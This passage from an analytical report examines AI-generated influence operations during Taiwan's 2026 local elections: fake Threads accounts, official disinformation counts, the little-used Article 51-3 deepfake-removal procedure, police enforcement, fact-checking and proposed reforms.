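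Even with these doubts, the recent videos seem to have done much better than the AI presenters of 2024. Better AI may have helped, but the videos may also have benefited from having more time to circulate. YouTube closed the presenters' channels within days, while "noxparable" videos circulated for 18 months.

### The fake accounts on Threads

In July and August 2025, Taiwanese voters decided whether to recall a group of opposition legislators. Doublethink Lab found 51 China-linked accounts that posed as Taiwanese women on dating sites to build an audience, and published the slogan "I am Taiwanese, and I oppose pan-green" in 91 posts (green is the DPP's colour). Separately, the fact-checking group FactLink reported that someone had used generative AI in an influence operation against the recall campaigners. Domestic opponents of the recalls would also have had a motive to run this operation.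 According to TaiwanPlus' *The Impact of AI-Generated Influence Operations on Taiwan’s Democracy*, FactLink considered this type of operation harder to debunk than disinformation.

A larger dating network appeared on Threads in May 2026. *Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts* (Lin, 2026), written for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, identified 294 accounts posing as women looking for Taiwanese husbands. Their profile pictures were AI-generated or taken from real influencers. Seventy posted identical dating profiles, and one account called Hsinchu's savoury rice noodles "sour and sweet". An analysis of 457 posts found that the operators worked mainly from 9 am to 7 pm, with a break at noon.

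Lin expected the accounts to turn political before the election, but none had done so by 24 June. The best evidence for Lin's expectation was that 118 of them had names combining an animal and a number, like the accounts in a network that attacked the DPP in February. NewsGuard could not definitively link the accounts to the Chinese government, and it didn't name a company behind them. The accounts could also be part of an ordinary fraud. Lin mentions a Chinese-operated romance scam, found by Graphika in the United States, that also used AI-enhanced profiles but had no political content.

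The same uncertainty applies to the nearly 2,700 Threads accounts that Taiwan flagged to Meta before the election. Almost all were less than four months old. One official told Reuters that such accounts often began by posting about everyday subjects like fortune-telling, then suddenly criticised the government, attacked candidates and said they would give up voting. Meta removed the accounts and said it had already disabled many of them, but denied that any of these "low-quality fake accounts" had posted about the election.

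These descriptions can't both be true of the same accounts, because a post about giving up voting is about an election. The official may have been describing the wider campaign, or a few accounts that Meta classified differently. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the posts. If Meta is right, Taiwan mostly found accounts that someone had prepared but not yet used, or had never meant for politics. The government report said only that the aim was "likely" to influence the elections. Removing the accounts was reasonable in either case, but their number is a poor measure of how much propaganda voters saw.

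### The accounts that people did see

After the election, Doublethink Lab reported that 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts had received 25 million views, an average of 250,000 each. The accounts were mostly critical of the DPP, according to CNA. Meta said that most of the accounts Taiwan had flagged had no followers, so the two groups were probably largely different. Taiwan's long list and Meta's dismissive reply may both have drawn attention away from a smaller number of accounts that mattered more.

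Doublethink Lab also worked with Vanderbilt on suspicious accounts active in October and November, using a Vanderbilt tool that looks for differences in language patterns, tone and word choice between people and automated accounts. Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, says the researchers found traditional, AI-powered and hybrid fake activity. They called some of the hybrids "cyberborgs", accounts that combine AI-generated images with content from human operators. A language detector could miss these if a person writes the text, and could flag a sincere user who polishes posts with AI. Its results therefore need supporting evidence, such as the office-hours posting that the researchers also found.

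Some accounts accused the DPP of corruption and poor governance. Others seemed to support the DPP but interacted with pro-China accounts in ways that amplified Beijing's narratives. Many mixed political posts with posts about food, animals and celebrities. Some spent months posting provocative AI-generated images on Instagram before they began posting political messages on Threads. Taiwanese officials had told Reuters that they hadn't found Instagram accounts similar to those they flagged on Threads, so investigators who watch only one app may miss how an account built its audience.

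Benson said the operators had been very patient and that AI was making convincing identities easier to create. This is a more modest change than the one GoLaxy promised. The personas seem to have attracted a broad audience and then mixed in politics, much as content farms did before generative AI. The researchers found no individual targeting, but they could have missed it, since public posts might look normal even if each user received a different message. Still, GoLaxy's documents alone are no reason to assume that it happened.

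### What the NSB is counting

According to Chew, the NSB reported more than 2.5 million "controversial" messages from China in the first nine months of 2026, about 48% more than a year earlier. This implies an earlier figure of about 1.69 million. The 2026 figure is the largest in the debate and one of the hardest to interpret.

A controversial message need not be false, and the total doesn't show how many different messages there were or how many people read them. If a program posts one article on 163 pages, a count of posts rises by 163 even if nobody reads any of them. AI makes this problem worse because it can easily reword the same message. The NSB may also have become better at finding such messages, or looked harder in an election year. The bureau attributes the whole total to China, although police say they struggle to trace election disinformation to its source.

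Police also saw a significant rise in false posts from overseas addresses in 2026, although many were unrelated to the election. Activity has probably increased, but the 48% figure doesn't mean that the operations reached 48% more people, let alone that their influence grew by that much.

### Winning votes or spreading distrust

Taiwanese security officials say the operators don't necessarily want people to support particular candidates, and that turning voters against each other is enough. Kuo of the National Police Agency said false posts unrelated to the election were meant to make people doubt the government and the democratic system. Jao gives a similar explanation for why China persists with campaigns that rarely convince anyone. If fakes are everywhere, people may stop believing anything, and politicians can dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend".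 Jao also cites evidence that China's goal is to distract the public, but this comes from a study of government-run posting inside China, where the audience and aims are different.

The content partly supports the simpler view that Beijing wants the DPP to lose. Most of the known videos attack the DPP, and the "noxparable" network also flattered KMT candidates. An operator who only wanted to discredit democracy would have reason to attack both parties. But investigators identify Chinese accounts partly by their agreement with Beijing's positions, so they are more likely to notice attacks on the DPP. Discrediting democracy and defeating the DPP also overlap as aims, because a DPP supporter who stays home in disgust helps the KMT.

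Material that appears to support a candidate can also harm them, and the apparent beneficiary is not a reliable clue to who made it. In October 2026, posters celebrating support for Shen as a "Yang wave", a pun on Shen's given name, appeared across Facebook fan pages. Hou Han-ting, a Taipei city councillor from the small New Party, implied that Shen's campaign had paid for them. Experts told Chew that disinformation can take the form of "fake support". The KMT had a similar problem when a mock film poster showed its Taipei mayor, Chiang Wan-an, as a gunman eliminating "three evils", including Shen. Chiang's office disowned the image and went to the police.

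On 28 November the KMT won 11 local governments and the DPP won 10, up from five for the DPP in 2022. The DPP's gain suggests that the campaign did not turn voters against it on a large scale, though the party might have won more without the campaign. Shen, the candidate whom the videos attacked most prominently, lost in Taipei, but to an incumbent mayor. Local elections also depend on candidates and local problems, and the number of governments each party won does not measure trust. Turnout is a closer measure of disgust with politics, but it also varies with how close the races are and how well the parties mobilise their supporters.

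## What has Taiwan done in response, and how well has it worked?

In 2023 Taiwan added Article 51-3 to its Public Officials Election and Recall Act to deal with deepfakes of candidates. The article can force a platform to take down a fake within two days, but candidates have barely used it. In 2026 the authorities relied mostly on criminal law and on asking platforms to remove material voluntarily. Fact-checkers and researchers exposed many of the operations, but there is little evidence on how much their work changed what voters believed.

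### How Article 51-3 works

Under the Act, only candidates, prospective candidates, officials facing a recall vote and lead proposers of a recall can start the procedure. If they learn of a deepfake of themselves on television, radio or the internet, they can fill in a form, pay a fee and ask the police for a forensic examination. They can apply from the day the authorities publish the election notice until the day before the vote.

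The police then have to decide both whether the clip was faked and whether people would believe it. The Act defines a deepfake as the product of computer synthesis or other technology that falsely shows a person's words or actions and is convincing enough for others to take it as real. Article 51-3 sets no deadline for this step.

If the police find that the clip is a deepfake, the applicant sends the police findings and a written removal request to the broadcaster or platform, with a copy to the election commission organising the vote. The two-day deadline starts when the request arrives. A platform must remove the clip or restrict access to it, and must keep the material, along with any records of who paid for it, for at least six months. A platform that leaves the clip up faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (roughly US$6,000 to US$300,000), and further fines if it still doesn't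 comply.

An earlier draft would have let the police themselves ask platforms to take down or correct deepfakes, Taipei Times reported in December 2022. The final version leaves the request to the person depicted. This makes it harder for the police to suppress a video on their own initiative, but the procedure won't start unless that person finds time to make the request during a campaign.

Under Article 104 of the same Act, spreading falsehoods to help or harm a candidate is punishable by up to five years in prison if it is likely to cause harm, or up to seven if done with a deepfake of a candidate. Prosecutors can bring charges under Article 104 without a removal request.

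### Why candidates did not use it

Eddy Yen-Ting Lin pressed the CEC, which runs Taiwan's elections, to publish how many removal requests it had received. Lin (2026) reported in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* that it had received none as of May 2026. The CEC's count may be incomplete, because under the Act a copy of each request goes to whichever commission is organising the election, which can be a local one. The procedure had also been available for only short periods, mainly before the parliamentary election of January 2024 and the recall votes of 2025. But suspected AI fakes appeared during both campaigns, so the lack of requests still needs explaining.

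One reason is that the law protects few people, and only for a short time. According to Eddy Lin, the election notice usually comes 40 to 120 days before the vote. The fake recording of Ko Wen-je appeared five months before the 2024 election, too early for this kind of complaint. Of the three main targets of the "noxparable" videos in 2026, only Puma Shen was a candidate, so Lai and Tsai could not have used Article 51-3 at any point in the campaign.

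The law is also weak in the last days before a vote, when a fake may do the most damage. If a video appears on the Thursday before a Saturday election and the police examine it immediately, a platform could still meet the two-day deadline while leaving the video up until polling day. A 2023 editorial republished by the Taiwan Tati Cultural and Educational Foundation described a fake audio tape, circulated during a campaign about two decades earlier, that accused Wu Den-yih, then mayor of Kaohsiung, of an affair. The editorial attributed Wu's defeat to the tape. Its effect on the result is uncertain, but a removal order two days later would have done little to help him.

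Forensic analysis can also be inconclusive. A 2023 video seemed to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice-premier, and a woman entering a hotel room together. According to Eddy Lin, police couldn't prove it was fake. Software can estimate whether a clip is synthetic, but a low score doesn't prove that it is real, and an uncertain result leaves the applicant without the finding that the law requires. Politicians therefore take a risk by requesting an examination, because opponents could present an inconclusive result as confirmation that the video is real.

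The definition is also a problem because, as Eddy Lin points out, the law gives no objective standard for when a clip is convincing and leaves the police rather than a court to separate deception from satire. Many of the videos described earlier, such as the one of Lai in a McDonald's uniform, would probably fall outside the definition anyway because few people would believe them.

Campaigns may also prefer quicker options. In September 2026, Chen Su-yueh, the DPP's candidate for magistrate of Changhua County, found videos on Facebook and Threads that used AI to fabricate statements by Chen, and that someone had paid to advertise. According to 焦點時報's *科技應走正道！陳素月團隊遏止 AI 深偽抹黑* (2026), Chen's team went to the police, and the next day wrote to the platforms demanding removal within two days under the election law. At a press conference, the team showed reporters its receipt from the police, but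 there was no mention of a forensic finding. Without one, the letter would not have started the legal deadline, though the platforms could still have acted on it. The press conference also let Chen deny the videos immediately.

### What the police did in 2026

The Interior Ministry published its election policing results on 3 December. Police had received 316 reports of election disinformation and referred 188 cases, involving 249 people, to prosecutors, according to *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads* (林, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster. Most of the material was on Facebook and Threads.

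Deepfakes were a small part of this work. Police carried out or accepted 21 forensic examinations of suspected deepfakes, 13 of them related to the election law. Two of the 13 came from candidates who had paid for an examination under Article 51-3, according to 東森美洲電視's *查賄移送逾1712人！內政部點名2亂象擬修法* (2026). Candidates therefore used the first stage of the procedure, but only twice in an election with 19,100 candidates. The ministry did not announce what the examinations found or whether either candidate then requested removal. The other 11 election-related examinations presumably served criminal investigations.

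Other reports made deepfakes look more common. A mid-November headline, 三立新聞網's *候選人根本沒說過！AI深偽影片盯上選舉 警狂抓「219件、176人送辦」* (2026), paired a warning about AI videos with a figure of 219 cases. That figure is consistent with the police's running total for all election disinformation, which stood at 251 a few days later.

Most of those 251 cases concerned local politics. Newtalk's *全國選舉假訊息共受理251件 直轄市長占14件* (2026) reports that 78 involved candidates for village or borough chief, 59 candidates for the councils of the six largest cities, and only 14 candidates for mayor of those cities. About two-thirds of the cases were online, and the rest were mostly anonymous smear letters, leaflets and other defamation. The 193 people referred by then were Taiwanese, according to Chew.

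Online cases rose 79%, from 95 in the 2022 local elections to 170 by mid-November 2026. But the share of all cases that police referred fell from 88% (152 of 173) in 2022 to 59% in 2026. Some of the 2026 investigations may still be open, and online suspects are harder to identify than people who put leaflets in letterboxes.

One case shows how hard it is to identify who is behind these campaigns. Accounts on a social media platform spread what appeared to be sexual images of a candidate. Police traced them to IP addresses in South Korea, India and Singapore, but said the operators had used foreign data centres and VPNs to hide who they were. The addresses therefore don't show where the operators were, and nobody has publicly attributed the case to China. Prosecutors are still investigating. The ministry separately listed nine cases of foreign interference, involving 47 people. At least one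 party-backed candidate is suspected of breaking the 2019 Anti-Infiltration Act. Thomson Foundation's *AI disinformation attacks Taiwan* explains that the act targets Chinese influence on politics, including the funding of politicians and media.

Chang Jung-hsing, head of the National Police Agency, said after the election that the law's provisions on deepfake audio and video may need to extend to false text and pictures. Article 104 already makes it a crime to spread election falsehoods in writing or pictures, and the Supreme Prosecutors Office (最高檢察署) guide *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023) lists that offence among those that could cover AI-generated images and text. Prosecutors can therefore charge the person behind a fake screenshot, but no election rule sets a deadline for a platform to remove it.

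The police depend on the platforms' own rules to get content removed. They sent platforms 57 removal notices during the campaign. By 3 December, the platforms had taken down 27 items, police were still following up on 29, and the authorities had blocked one website's domain. A removal rate of just under half is modest, but it is hard to judge without knowing what the other posts contained, since platforms may have had good reason to leave some of them up.

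### Other official measures

In June 2026 the Supreme Prosecutors Office told every district office to set up a centre for major disinformation cases and gave Taipei's office responsibility for deepfakes of national importance. The centres can issue corrections, ask platforms to remove content and ask police to arrange domain blocking, according to Washinmura's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026). Prosecutors can therefore act when a candidate does not, but the two-day deadline doesn't apply to their requests. The Interior Ministry's results don't show how many removals began with these centres.

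Police told people to report fakes through the Ministry of Digital Affairs' reporting network, and the Central Election Commission ran advertisements warning voters about false information. Neither measure seems to have a published evaluation. Officials also flagged suspicious Threads accounts to Meta, which removed them.

The election law has gone unused against deepfakes, but it also regulates campaign advertising. Advertisements must name who paid for them. Media companies and online services may not accept them from clients in China, Hong Kong, Macau or foreign countries, and must keep records of each advertisement and its target audience for four years. These records could help investigators trace a paid deepfake like the one in Changhua, but the rules don't help with unpaid posts from fake accounts.

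The National Communications Commission, Taiwan's media regulator, drafted a broader law on platforms, the Digital Intermediary Services Act, which would have let government agencies ask courts to restrict illegal content. Critics saw the draft as a threat to free speech, and the commission shelved it in 2022, within months of drafting it.

The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, which Taiwan enacted in December 2025, adds little for now. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it sets out seven general principles, including transparency and accountability, and a framework for future rules. The Ministry of Digital Affairs has since issued a risk classification that other agencies can use in writing rules for their own fields. An agency could use it to require labels on political deepfakes, but would first have to write a rule to that effect.

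### Fact-checkers and researchers

Police refer the public to civil society groups, recommending the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Cofacts and MyGoPen (張, 2026, *選舉倒數10天！假訊息案件激增 刑事局公布6大常見選舉假訊息*). The Taiwan FactCheck Center's professional staff look for original footage, consult experts and publish a verdict with their reasoning. They often investigate more than the claim itself, as when they examined the 101 accounts that spread the rumours about Lai's private life.

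Cofacts relies on volunteers to check suspicious messages that LINE users forward to its chatbot. The chatbot first searches a public database for an existing reply. If there isn't one, the user can submit the message to the volunteers. Fact-checkers cannot monitor closed chats, but this lets them see the messages that people in those chats choose to send.

One message on Cofacts warned that anyone who mentioned the presidential election on Facebook or LINE after midnight would be fined NT$500,000, and called this a DPP trick. A volunteer replied that the message had confused two old rules, a ban on campaigning on polling day and a ban on publishing polls in the last ten days, and linked to CEC pages on both. Readers could check the answer against those pages, which matters when the author is a volunteer. The rumour was also easier to answer than a video that simply makes Lai look ridiculous,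 because it made a definite claim about the law.

The Taiwan FactCheck Center has also tried to counter rumours of vote-rigging by explaining how counting works before false videos appear. Unless only one candidate is standing, each polling station must have at least two monitors nominated by the candidates or their parties, and they can't all come from one party. A voter who knows this has some reason to doubt a clip of supposed fraud. But fraud videos still drew millions of views around the 2024 election, and nobody knows how many more people would have believed them without the warnings.

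Public monitoring by research groups has the clearest record of results. YouTube closed the "Secret History" channels soon after Austin Wang exposed them in January 2024. The response was slower in 2026. The "noxparable" videos circulated for many months, and Doublethink Lab published its findings on Threads accounts only after the vote. Other groups monitor Taiwanese politicians. Citizen Congress Watch, for example, keeps a database on legislators that includes those who spread disinformation for political gain, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*.

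Few of the many figures on this work measure its effect. Cofacts shows how many people have recently looked at each message, and Taiwan AI Labs counted troll comments, but neither number measures whether a correction changed anyone's mind. There seems to be no published measurement of how fact-checking affected beliefs or votes in the 2024 or 2026 elections. Melbourne Asia Review reports that it is hard to reach people outside their usual echo chambers, so the people who see a correction may often be those who already doubted the claim.

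### The parody of President Lai

On 24 July 2026, Wei Chun-yu, a former KMT youth director who makes satirical videos, released a short film about cooking oil contaminated with benzopyrene, a carcinogen. In the film, the benzopyrene introduces itself in a voice almost identical to Lai's. The video promoted a KMT protest the next day over the government's handling of the contamination. According to Wei's account, reported by Eddy Lin, police came to his home within two days to ask whether the video was his and whether he planned to remove it. The National Police Agency replied that the officers only wanted to check facts and had not asked him to remove it.

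The Criminal Investigation Bureau found signs of AI-generated audio. The Interior Ministry said the video might involve forgery, defamation and breaches of personal-data law. According to 三立新聞網, the ministry told parliament in a report on 29 July that police had used no compulsory measures and had not restricted Wei's right to express an opinion. The Presidential Office accepted that the law protects parody but said this did not cover using someone's voice without permission. The KMT accused the government of selective enforcement and attempted censorship.

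The government had some support from legal experts. An experienced lawyer told CNA that deepfakes are not always illegal, but that one that would make an ordinary person think the speaker had really made it could be forgery or defamation. Chen Chih-hsiung, dean of the law school at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, went further, telling 三立新聞網 that imitating a head of state is a national security matter. Chen cited the fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to surrender. Chen also thought Wei's video might break the election law because the parties had already chosen many of their candidates.

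The comparison with Zelensky is weak. A fake order to surrender works only if soldiers believe it, whereas few listeners would believe that Lai had called himself a carcinogen. Some might have thought that Lai had recorded the narration, and a label could have prevented that mistake. Police software can detect that AI made the voice, but it can't determine whether the video would deceive people, which was the main question.

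The KMT's charge of selective enforcement is harder to assess because neither side seems to have shown how police treated similar parodies of KMT politicians. Still, a police visit can discourage satire even without an order to remove anything. The risk is real in Taiwan because the law already allows criminal penalties for some political speech. The Future of Free Speech (2023) notes that the constitutional court has upheld criminal punishment for defamation and cites Article 104 as an example of a limit on political speech.

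Wei's video was still online on 1 October. Nobody has suggested that China was involved in it. Wei was easier for police to find than people who run accounts through foreign VPNs, so tougher rules could affect Taiwanese satirists more than the operations the rules are meant to stop.

### Proposed changes

After the election, the Interior Ministry said it would study compulsory removal of online disinformation, using the deepfake procedure as a model. This would address Chang's complaint about text and pictures, but it would also make the problem of judgement worse. Police can at least test a recording for signs of editing, but they have no equivalent test for whether a post about a mayor's record is false or just unfair.

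Hsu Hsin-ying, a KMT legislator running for magistrate of Hsinchu County, had raised this problem in July. CNEWS匯流新聞網's *揭「AI深偽抹黑」鑑識漏洞　徐欣瑩憂恐動搖年底選舉* (2026) reports Hsu's objection that local police were being asked to decide within hours what judges might take months to settle, and that the police could become a tool of one party. Hsu also warned that the Criminal Investigation Bureau, the only police body with the forensic software, could face more than a hundred requests a day just before the vote. That did not happen, as there were only 21 examinations in the whole campaign, but it still could if reforms lead more people to use the procedure.

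Chin Meng-hua, a law professor also at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, wants the law to require clear labels on political content that uses AI to simulate someone's voice or image, with specific penalties for passing it off as real, according to CNA. Such a law would have given Wei a simple rule to follow and left police with less to interpret. Covert operators would ignore it, though a missing label might give platforms an easier reason to remove their videos. Courts could also block it. Eddy Lin notes that a US federal judge permanently blocked a California law on election deepfakes in August 2025 because it violated free speech. Taiwan's courts have not yet ruled on Article 51-3.

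The ministry also wants to consider identity checks for social media users, based on those for advertisers, to make fake accounts harder to create in bulk. Taiwan passed a law against online fraud in 2024, and Audrey Tang says deepfake impersonation scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. That success may not carry over to political disinformation, because scammers have to collect money, which leaves a trail, and people running political accounts don't. Identity checks would also take anonymity away from ordinary users, including Chinese dissidents and people who criticise their own government. And a well-funded operation could still pay Taiwanese people to use their verified accounts.
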